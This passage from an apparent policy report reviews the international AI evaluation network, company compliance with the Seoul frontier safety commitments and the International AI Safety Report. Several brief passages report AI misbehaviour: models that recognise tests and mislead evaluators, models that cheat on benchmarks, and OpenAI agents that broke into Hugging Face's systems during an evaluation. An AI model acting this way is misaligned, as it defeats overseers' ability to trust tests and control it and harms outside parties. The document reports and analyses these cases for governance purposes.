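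The name suits what the members had been doing, since all three exercises were about measurement. But their stated purpose had also changed. In 2024, it was to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggest ways to reduce them. By 2026, it was to build trust and support "confident adoption". Good measurement serves both purposes, but the earlier one gave the members more reason to recommend what should happen after a worrying result.

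The American and British governments describe their aims differently. NIST says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI founded the Network and takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". Narayan, the British AI minister, spoke of making trust "the foundation of progress". A narrow technical agenda may help governments with such different aims keep working together, because they can agree on how to report a test without agreeing on what to do about the result.

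### What the members agreed in February 2026

The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement from the San Diego discussions. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat it. They should choose settings that suit their purpose, such as measuring a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. They should check the quality of their results, state how uncertain they are, and report each evaluation separately. Their main findings should make sense to people without technical training, and their tests should account for different languages and cultures.

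Few evaluators would object to any of this. The five questions that the members left open are more revealing, especially whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", an explanation of how the ability being tested could lead to real-world harm. For example, a model might solve 40% of a set of hacking challenges, but that figure alone does not show whether a criminal could use the model to break into a hospital's network. Evaluators would also need to know which skills the attack requires and whether the challenges test them.

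Members had also not agreed on which tests to prioritise, what information to withhold, or how flexible a standard report should be. The last question was how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it. A bank's chatbot, for instance, may combine a model with filters, instructions and access to customer records.

Individual members then wrote papers on some of these questions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for more attention to whole systems, because those are what people use. The Canadian contribution, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, also lists posts from the French institute and the safety unit of the EU AI Office. These are the views of separate institutes, so the Network as a whole has not yet settled the questions.

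### The guide of July 2026

The members completed their first best-practice guide in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. They wrote it for third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test models they did not make, often for a business or a government. The guide covers tests that software or another AI model can mark, and assumes the evaluator will use existing tests.

Much of the advice in *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, corresponds to problems from the joint exercises. *Best Practice* advises evaluators to compare an AI judge's marks with human marks on a representative sample, begin with small trial runs, and keep complete records of the model's answers and the settings used. They should also read some of those records, because an average score can hide a software fault or cheating by the model. If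 a model says it thinks it is being tested, evaluators should report this with the result.

The guide also explains how to improve prompts without distorting the final score. An evaluator who keeps rewriting a prompt until the model does well on a set of questions may end up with a prompt that works only for those questions. The members call this one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. They recommend dividing the questions into three separate groups: two to five questions for exploring how the model behaves, about 70% to 80% of the total for improving the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score only.

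Suppose an evaluator has 200 questions and uses 5 for exploration, 145 for improving the prompts and 50 for the final test. If the model answers half of those 50 correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. Splitting the questions avoids one problem but leaves less data for the final score. The members call their percentages a rule of thumb and say that the number of questions in each group usually matters more. An evaluator with thousands of questions would not need to use most of them to improve the prompts.

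The guide leaves out many of the tests that matter most for frontier models, including attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of whether a model helps people carry out dangerous tasks, though the members say that many of their recommendations also apply to agents. Although shared approaches to interpreting results were one of the Network's four priorities in 2024, the guide does not explain how to interpret them, so an evaluator could follow every recommendation and still not know whether a score is cause for concern.

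The members chose automated tests because new evaluators are likely to start with them. They plan further guides, particularly on agents. This order is reasonable for teaching beginners, but it means the Network's most developed guidance does not yet cover the UK institute's most important tests, such as simulated cyberattacks.

### Who uses the guidance and the tools?

Most public signs of uptake come from the network's members. Australia put the guide on a government website soon after it appeared. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains the guide's contents to organisations that assess AI for businesses and public bodies. This may bring the guide to more readers, but it does not show that any of them changed how they test.

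European rules could give companies a reason to use the guide. The Network's members point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. The guide could help companies meet those requirements, which would give the Network some influence over tests whose results regulators will read. But companies could also rely on other guidance, including the American draft that the members drew on heavily.

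The evidence that the institutes share software is stronger. Inspect, which the UK institute developed, and Moonshot, which Singapore uses, let an evaluator run a test on different models and record the results in a standard form. The three institutes in the pilot tried both. Singapore later used Moonshot for its part of the agent exercise, and the British-led cybersecurity tests used Inspect. In the language exercise, members in several countries used Inspect to examine the same records, so they no longer had to check whether their software was causing the differences.

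The Network's guide recommends both programs to outside evaluators, partly because many public benchmarks are ready to use with them. If more evaluators adopt the programs, it will be hard to tell how much the Network contributed, because both were available before its launch and an evaluator might choose either one just to save time.

Rebecca Finlay, who leads the Partnership on AI, has called the Network one of the summit series' "most tangible policy innovations". In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026), she proposes linking the institutes with the UN's scientific panel on AI, which could give more countries a say in what evaluators measure. Her praise is better supported by the Network's existence and working methods than by its influence on companies, for which there is little public evidence.

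### Agreements between two countries

The institutes also work together in pairs. The United Kingdom and Canada began a partnership in May 2024, before either the Network or the Canadian institute existed. The *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) provided for staff secondments, shared priority access to British computing power, and a joint research programme.

The UK and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will share information on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI and work together on technical standards. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which is a rather weak commitment given that they had announced a secondment scheme more than two years earlier.

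The new agreement goes further than the Network in one important way. The full statement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, provides for sharing sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only four of the Network's ten members belong to the alliance. If the UK institute found a new way to make a model help with a cyberattack, it could share the details through the Five Eyes without sending them to the whole Network.

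The United Kingdom and Australia reached a similar agreement in May 2026. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes plans for their institutes to share research and information on frontier AI, work on testing methods and possibly exchange staff. Australia and Canada have also agreed to exchange information and do joint research.

British ministers have presented this kind of cooperation as part of a wider strategy. In April 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers", including France, Germany and Canada. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), she said many countries wanted to learn from the UK institute, whose evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview had attracted interest abroad. She added that working with them should not weaken Britain's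 relationship with the United States.

Governments still sign broader texts. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published in November and separate from the 2025 summit statement, says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Such political support may help the institutes, but it does not settle what they can share with each other.

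The most demanding joint tests so far involved only two countries. In 2024, the British and American institutes together tested unreleased versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and they later wrote a joint paper on how to analyse test records. Small groups can protect secrets more easily, and a company has fewer institutes to trust. However, the agreements with Canada and Australia mainly describe intentions, so the public evidence of cooperation is better inside the Network, where members have published their methods, results and mistakes.

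### Is better method enough?

A government could not have used any of the results of the joint exercises to decide whether a particular product was safe. Members used mostly public benchmarks, which may have been in a model's training data, and their samples were often small. They tested no unreleased frontier model, and the report on the agent exercise did not name the models tested.

The members answer that they never intended the results for that purpose. They described the pilot as a proof of concept and said that the agent exercise was mainly about problems of method. The scores support this defence. Three expert institutes differed by several points on school maths because of their software settings, so a joint verdict on a dangerous capability would have been premature. An open-weight model was also a sensible choice for learning, since every institute could run it and publish what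 went wrong.

This defence is less convincing as a reason to continue in the same way. By July 2026, the members had common software, agreed principles and a written procedure, so they could now apply a single method to a named frontier model and publish a joint result. They might not need early access, since one of the agents in the 2025 exercise was already a closed model. A test could lead a company to improve its safeguards even after a release, as CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent did.

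A joint verdict would be politically harder than a joint method. A finding signed by both CAISI and the EU AI Office could be used as evidence in a European case against an American company, even though CAISI is supposed to resist burdensome foreign rules. The members could avoid part of this problem by publishing a common score and letting each government interpret it, but they would still have to choose a test that some company might fail.

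## Have companies kept the safety promises they made in Seoul?

Of the 20 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 12 have published the frontier safety framework they promised, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Only about half of those frameworks contain all the central parts. The hardest promise to keep was to hold back a model whose risks the company could not control, and several leading companies have since weakened it.

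### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* names 16 signatories, including Zhipu AI from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. The commitments are voluntary and apply only to frontier models.

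The full text, published in AGORA's online collection of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is more demanding than most summit texts. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable without adequate countermeasures, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples. A definition at the end adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

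The companies also promised to describe in advance how they would keep risks below the thresholds, and what they would do if a model reached one. They would continue developing or deploying a model only if they judged the risk remaining after safeguards to be low enough. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy it at all.

Suppose Northgate sets its threshold at a model that helps someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, and its tests suggest that its new model can do this. Northgate can release the model if it builds a filter that reliably blocks such help. If testers keep getting past the filter and nobody can fix it, Northgate has promised not to release the model. This applies even if a competitor already sells a similar model, because the commitments contain no exception for what competitors do.

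The Seoul commitments leave companies a lot of discretion. Each company writes its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. It should consider outside evaluations and consult its home government only "as appropriate". It can keep details private if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. It may also change its approach as the science develops, provided it publishes its reasons.

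The signatories also affirmed good practices such as testing models for severe threats, protecting unreleased models from theft, and publicly reporting what their models can and cannot do. The promise that outsiders could check most easily was that every signatory would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the summit in France, which opened on 10 February 2025.

### Who published a framework?

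Four more companies joined after Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added organisations to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, though the newcomers may have agreed earlier. All 20 companies can be sorted using *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models.

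| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Published after Seoul and by the Paris deadline | Magic\*, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon |
| Draft by the deadline, final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Published late | NVIDIA\* |
| Published something else | IBM, Samsung Electronics |
| Never published | 01.AI\*, Inflection AI, MiniMax\*, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

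\* Joined after the Seoul summit.

Ten companies met the deadline in full and an eleventh had a draft. NVIDIA was slightly late. An earlier version of METR's list included the other eleven frameworks but not NVIDIA's, which had appeared by the March edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). IBM summarised how it already governed AI, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR does not count either as a framework for severe risks.

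Before the deadline, companies presented their progress at a conference that the UK institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, held in November 2024. Dennis and colleagues, who describe the conference, hoped that more Chinese companies would sign and publish frameworks. Two did sign, 01.AI and MiniMax, but none of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework. Mistral, the best-known French AI company, missed the deadline set for the Paris summit.

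Later counts show little progress. METR still counted 12 frameworks in December 2025. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) listed Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) as signatories that still had no published framework. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had earlier recorded Z.ai's framework as published, but METR never listed one, so the later entry is probably right.

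Counting documents is the most generous way to measure compliance. The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, checked the original 16 signatories against each component of the commitments and reported in the week after the Paris summit that most had fallen short on at least one. Its examples included xAI, Mistral and Meta, although Meta had published its framework on time.

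### What do the frameworks contain?

Three organisations have compared the frameworks in different ways. The simplest comparison is the December 2025 edition of METR's study, which checks each framework for nine common elements, such as protecting a model from theft, without assessing their quality. All 12 frameworks describe some safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability, but METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in only nine of them.

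Three of the elements closely match the central promise made in Seoul: thresholds, conditions for stopping deployment and conditions for stopping development. Only the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all three, so by this measure six of the 20 signatories had put the whole central promise in writing. Cohere's framework had none of the three elements.

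Cohere also chose different risks from most of its peers. Its framework concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. Cohere explicitly rejects the risk of models acting or copying themselves without human control, because it considers the research immature. In Seoul, however, companies committed to frameworks focused on severe risks.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the quality of the 12 frameworks in much more detail. It scored them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is in charge. Scores on each criterion range from 0%, where the framework does not mention it, to 100%, where the framework could hardly do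 better. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The benchmark is much stricter than the Seoul commitments, and the researchers call it aspirational, so the scores don't measure how far a company kept those commitments. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion from its competitors would score 54%, which may be a more useful number. The typical framework could therefore score about three times as high using only existing practices.

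Some of the weaknesses do bear directly on the Seoul promises. Many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a model has crossed one. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. It was often unclear who could stop a release, and seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

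The study covers only what companies wrote, so a careful company with a vague document scores worse than a careless one with a good document. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasoning behind each score for others to check.

The third comparison is the fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and gave it to seven outside experts. The experts graded each company from A to F in six areas, including safety frameworks. They chose how to weigh the evidence within each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

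| Company | Elements of the Seoul promise that METR found | Score from Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade from the Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All three | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | All three | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | All three | 24% | – |
| Meta | All three | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | All three | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | All three | 18% | – |
| Amazon | Thresholds, stopping deployment | 18% | – |
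| xAI | Thresholds, stopping deployment | 16% | D |
| NVIDIA | Stopping development | 16% | – |
| Magic | Thresholds, stopping development | 11% | – |
| Naver | Stopping deployment | 10% | – |
| Cohere | None | 8% | – |

The three comparisons rank the companies in a fairly similar order, especially at the top. But they are not fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, though not its scores. The comparisons also date from different times. METR and SaferAI both assessed the version of Anthropic's framework that the company replaced in February 2026, so their results for Anthropic are out of date.

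None of these studies can show whether companies follow their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute surveys companies about this, and in 2026 it recorded Anthropic and Meta as having "substantially implemented" theirs, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. xAI was in the higher category in the previous edition, based on its own survey answer, but it did not answer the 2026 survey and its rating fell.

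### The disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a company usually reports its safety tests. Google said the release was experimental and that it had tested the model internally. Critics thought the experimental label made little difference because anyone could use the model. Google published a short model card in mid-April and more detail later that month.

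In August 2025, 60 British MPs and members of the House of Lords signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models underwent rigorous safety checks, some of them by the UK institute and other outside testers.

The wording of the commitments gives each side some support. The signatories promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, and to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks. But the commitments set no deadline for publishing, and they require companies to assess a model before deploying it, not to publish the assessment by then. Google could therefore have kept to the letter of the commitments even if the public knew very little about its model at release. If the aim was to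 let outsiders check a company's claims, a report published weeks after launch is much less useful.

The case against xAI is stronger. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its framework had said it would share evaluation results. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's abilities in cybersecurity tests exceeded specific thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published the following month, omitted those thresholds. This does not prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but they did not restrain the company.

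### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first frontier safety framework. In early versions, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for the safeguards it had. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic has since revised the policy four times.

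In its announcement, Anthropic gave several reasons for replacing the pledge. It said that tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Some of the safeguards it had planned for the most capable models, such as protecting them from theft by a determined state, were probably beyond any single company. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic instead promised to publish safety goals and report regularly on its models' risks.

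The argument about competitors is serious. If five companies sell a model with some dangerous ability, a sixth that holds its own back loses money and influence but changes little else. A company that stays at the frontier can also do safety research on the most capable models and show others good practice.

But every company can make the same argument. Suppose two rivals finish models that cross their thresholds, and neither has adequate safeguards. Each releases its model because the other is about to. Both have followed their own policies, but the public faces a risk that both had called intolerable.

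The Seoul commitments could have helped with this problem, because the main competitors made the same promise on the same day. But they could not solve it, because nobody could enforce the promise and each company had reason to doubt the others. When Anthropic changed its policy, six signatories had still not published a framework.

Under the Seoul commitments, a company that changes its approach should say so publicly and explain why, and Anthropic did. That is better than the common practice, since Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. But the commitments let companies change how they meet their promises, and it is hard to read that as permission to drop one. Anthropic's new policy makes a pause depend on competitors, which is a weaker promise than the one in the Seoul text.

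The Future of Life Institute's expert panel concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened their pledges. OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements if competitors release risky models, and the panel thought that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause in earlier versions of its framework. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel still gave Anthropic's framework the best grade because it was the most detailed, with a named officer responsible for it and some outside review.

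In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both said they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development. For that to happen, they said, well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time and on terms that others could verify. Neither company offered to go first, and their proposals did not define what would start or end a pause.

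### Would the companies have written frameworks anyway?

The Seoul summit did not prompt the first frameworks. METR proposed the idea in 2023, Anthropic published its policy that September, and OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind published its framework only days before the Seoul summit, so the summit may have affected the timing. The British government had also pressed companies to publish safety policies before Bletchley, so the early summits may deserve a little credit for the first frameworks.

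The other 17 signatories are a better test. Nine of them published a framework after they signed or after the Seoul summit, and six of the nine did so in the first days of February 2025, just before the deadline. That timing is difficult to explain without the summit. Reputation and approaching European regulation gave the companies reasons to write such documents eventually, but not to do so in the same two weeks.

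It is harder to say whether some of the nine would eventually have written a framework anyway. A comparison with companies that did not sign would help, but there are few of them. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, seven signed, and five of those published a framework. The two that did not sign, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have not published one. This pattern fits the idea that signing mattered, but the difference may have more to do with the countries where companies operate. DeepSeek and Alibaba are both Chinese, as is Z.ai, which signed but has not published a framework either. China has its own rules for AI services, and they do not require this kind of framework.

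The summit probably led several companies to adopt safety frameworks sooner, and may have caused some frameworks that would not otherwise exist. Those frameworks are a real achievement as output, and nine more companies adopting the practice also counts as uptake. There is much less evidence that the summit affected companies' decisions. The best examples of a framework influencing how a company handled a model come from companies that had one before Seoul. For instance, OpenAI added stronger safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, which it said met its framework's "critical" threshold for cyber risk, but it had adopted the first version of that framework in 2023.

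The frameworks that Seoul most clearly brought about are among the weakest. Of the nine later companies, all but G42 and Meta scored 18% or less in the SaferAI study. Several of the nine do not build the most capable models, so they have had fewer occasions to use a threshold.

### How much of the promise became law?

Legislators, mainly in the European Union and three American states, have since made some of the same practices compulsory or nearly so.

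The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company can follow it to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks, the Act's term for the most serious risks, must give the EU AI Office a framework. They must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one the model has not yet reached, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

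Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the code. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign, though the AI Act still applies to it. Mistral never published the framework it promised in Seoul, but because it signed the code, it may have to give one to European officials if it makes a model with systemic risks. The public would not necessarily see it.

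California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring what companies promised in Seoul about publication. Large frontier developers must write a framework, publish it on their websites and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and assesses whether a model has reached them. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation of its framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

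The law makes a precise promise more valuable to the public but riskier for the company that makes it, which gives companies an awkward incentive to be vague. If Northgate writes that it will stop deployment when a model completes 50% of a set of cyberattack tasks, and then continues at 55%, it has clearly violated its framework. If it writes that it "may consider further measures" at high levels of capability, it is hard to see what would count as a violation.

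SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to Mondaq, gives them 72 hours. Both laws allow only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Seoul commitments contained no such deadline. According to the Future of Life Institute, many frontier companies face or will soon face obligations under these two laws and Illinois's SB 315.

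These laws use the same vocabulary of frameworks and thresholds as the Seoul commitments, but similar wording does not show where lawmakers got the idea. Three leading companies were already using frameworks before the summit, so the laws and the commitments could both have drawn on those. METR has printed passages from the European code and SB 53 next to the matching parts of company frameworks. Some people did expect in 2024 that the commitments would lead to laws. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that they would help lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation".

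SB 53 provides the most direct evidence that lawmakers built on the companies' voluntary frameworks. In the law's findings, the California legislature says that the major developers had already voluntarily made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The legislature credits the developers, not the Seoul summit. The summit may still have helped indirectly, because it is easier to describe something as best practice when 12 companies do it than when three do. For the European code and the other two state laws, public comparisons show only that they resemble the companies' frameworks.

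Legal duties may now matter more than the original promise. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but it thought the new versions still lacked, in places, measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear lines of authority. SB 53 requires companies to follow the policy they have written, but it lets them decide whether that policy includes a commitment to stop, which was the hardest part of the original promise.

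### The company commitments in New Delhi

Companies, including leading American developers and several Indian ones, made new voluntary commitments at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. They promised to share anonymised findings about how people use AI, so that governments can better understand its effects on jobs and skills. They also promised to improve the testing of models in more languages and cultural settings.

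Both aims are worthwhile, and the second fits what the Network found when it tested safeguards in ten languages. But companies can meet both without setting a threshold, assessing a severe risk or holding back a model. The New Delhi commitments therefore do not replace or update the Seoul ones, and they put no pressure on the companies that had still not published a framework a year after the deadline.

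It will also be harder to tell whether companies have kept promises to share findings or improve tests, because these have no obvious finishing point. Anyone can check whether a framework exists, which is why METR could keep a simple public list. But a company that already publishes data on how people use its chatbot could claim it had already met the promise to share findings when it signed.

The tracking that Partnership on AI promised after New Delhi should cover these commitments too. The organisation planned to discuss progress with others at a UN technology conference and the UN's Global Dialogue in 2026, before the Geneva summit. Its members include some of the companies whose promises it would have to assess. Existing trackers of the Seoul commitments have been most useful when they named the companies that had published nothing, so Partnership on AI would need to be willing to do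 the same for New Delhi.

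## How is the International AI Safety Report made, and who uses it?

A team of about 30 people writes the International AI Safety Report. Governments can comment on drafts but cannot approve or block the text. The writers produced an interim edition, two full editions and two shorter updates in less than two years. Officials have cited the report and held events about it, but there is little public evidence that it has changed a decision.

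### From the mandate to the final text

The British government commissioned the report after the Bletchley summit, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. Staff at the UK institute and at Mila, a Montreal AI research institute, run the secretariat, which gives the writers practical support.

According to Bengio and colleagues, planning for the 2026 edition took from February to July 2025, after which two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, worked with chapter leads and a wider writing group. The press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), credits more than 100 experts with authorship, but that figure includes people who only advised on the text.

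Outside specialists read the early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft to an advisory panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the main developers could comment on how the draft described the risks of their own products.

Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one member of the advisory panel. Some nominees are academics and others are officials. For the 2025 edition, China chose a researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the United Arab Emirates chose an official from its Ministry of Cabinet Affairs. The panel gives only technical feedback, so a country that "backs" the report has nominated someone to comment on it, but its government does not necessarily agree with the findings.

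The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio has final responsibility for the text. Bengio (2025) stressed in his foreword to the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* that the British government had agreed to give the scientists complete independence. They still depend on it for their secretariat, and they assess the value of safety testing, which is the UK institute's main work. The government has no vote on their conclusions, but it therefore has an interest in some of them.

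### What would line-by-line approval change?

The UN climate panel, Sunak's model for the report, gives governments far more control. Scientists write its long assessments over several years. Delegates from member governments then meet to approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The scientists attend and can resist wording that does not match their evidence.

Suppose a draft AI report included the sentence "safeguards on current models often fail against skilled attackers". Under the climate panel's procedure, a government that wanted to protect its AI industry could hold out for "may sometimes fail", and other delegations might give in so that the meeting could finish. The AI report's procedure lets that government's nominee suggest the same change, but the writers can reject it.

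A government that has argued over and approved a sentence in a climate panel report will find it awkward to dispute that sentence later, so climate negotiators can start from findings their governments have already accepted. No government has accepted the AI report's findings in this way, and a minister who dislikes one can ignore it. The AI report contains no policy recommendations, which makes it harder to dismiss as political but also leaves governments with nothing specific to answer.

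For now, the AI report's design probably suits its subject better than a negotiated summary would. The evidence changes within months, and negotiation would let the governments of the leading AI countries veto sentences about their own companies. Governments could still take more responsibility without changing the text, for example by stating at each summit which findings they accept and what they plan to do about them.

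### How the conclusions on severe risks changed

Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), which came out in time for the Seoul summit. They thought AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and a loss of human control could emerge as models improved, but noted that researchers disagreed about how likely this was. They attributed much of the disagreement to different expectations about how fast AI would advance and how well society would respond, and included a short section called "Differing views".

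The number of experts had grown to 96 by the first full edition, in January 2025. That edition added a discussion of open-weight models and set out the gaps in the evidence more clearly. It described growing evidence for the severe risks, but the experts still interpreted it very differently. Some thought such harms were decades away, while others thought they could come within a few years.

That edition was out of date before it was published. The writers finished on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI then announced test results for a new model, o3. It did much better than earlier models in programming and scientific reasoning, and did well on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had thought was out of reach. He added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the experts assessed its risks. He said there was not yet enough information to confirm or rule out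 major new dangers from o3.

The first of two shorter updates appeared in October 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best systems could complete half of a set of software and reasoning tasks that take people more than two hours. A year earlier, they could do this only with tasks that take people 18 minutes. The update also noted companies' new safeguards against biological misuse, and a few laboratory studies in which models recognised a test and misled the evaluators, though it was unclear whether this would happen in ordinary use.

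The second update, later that year, was about managing risks. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, but how well these worked in practice remained uncertain.

The second full edition, published on 3 February 2026, was more definite about misuse. It concluded that criminals and state-linked attackers were already using AI in cyber operations. In one competition, an AI agent had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The report said it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

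They were less certain about biological weapons. AI systems could provide expert-level laboratory instructions, but the difficulty of getting and handling materials might still stop an attacker. They concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision.

The 2026 edition was also narrower. The 2025 edition had covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the new one concentrated on risks from the most capable systems. It kept some social questions, including effects on jobs and on people's ability to think for themselves. It also added forecasts and four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to rapid acceleration.

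### What has happened since the 2026 edition?

The 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025, so it covers none of the models released in 2026. Its account of cyber risk is now too mild, given how Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra performed in later tests. Later evidence, most clearly from Astra, supports its finding that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

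The conclusion on loss of control is harder to judge. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an evaluation broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, assessed the incident in September. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together in a real system.

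The UN panel and his own team defined loss of control differently, so this does not directly contradict what his team had written seven months earlier, although it appears to. The UN panel defines it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, while the 2026 edition defines it as a system operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. People stopped the agents in July, so the incident does not refute the 2026 edition under its own definition. But it makes the statement that current systems "lack the capabilities" much less reassuring, because a system can do serious damage before anyone regains control.

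### Did the United States back the 2026 edition?

The US government did not back the 2026 report. In 2025, its nominee to the advisory panel was Saif Khan of the Commerce Department. The 2026 list has nominees from the other 29 countries but none from the United States. The October 2025 update still referred to a panel from 30 countries, so the United States may have withdrawn late in the process.

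When the second edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put its name to the final version. The Commerce Department did not answer a journalist's question about the decision, and the US government has not explained it publicly. The government may have disliked the content or wanted less to do with international projects of this kind.

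At the New Delhi summit later that month, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, said "we totally reject global governance of AI" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Bucking 'Huge Consensus' at India Summit, Trump Admin Opposes Global AI Guardrails*, 2026). He was describing American policy in general, not the report, which proposes no system of governance. The United States was still willing to endorse some international texts on AI, including the New Delhi declaration.

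The withdrawal had little effect on the writing. Researchers at American universities remained among the writers and advisers, and American companies reviewed the draft. But the report may have lost influence in Washington, which matters because the US government has more power over the leading AI companies than any other government.

### Who uses it?

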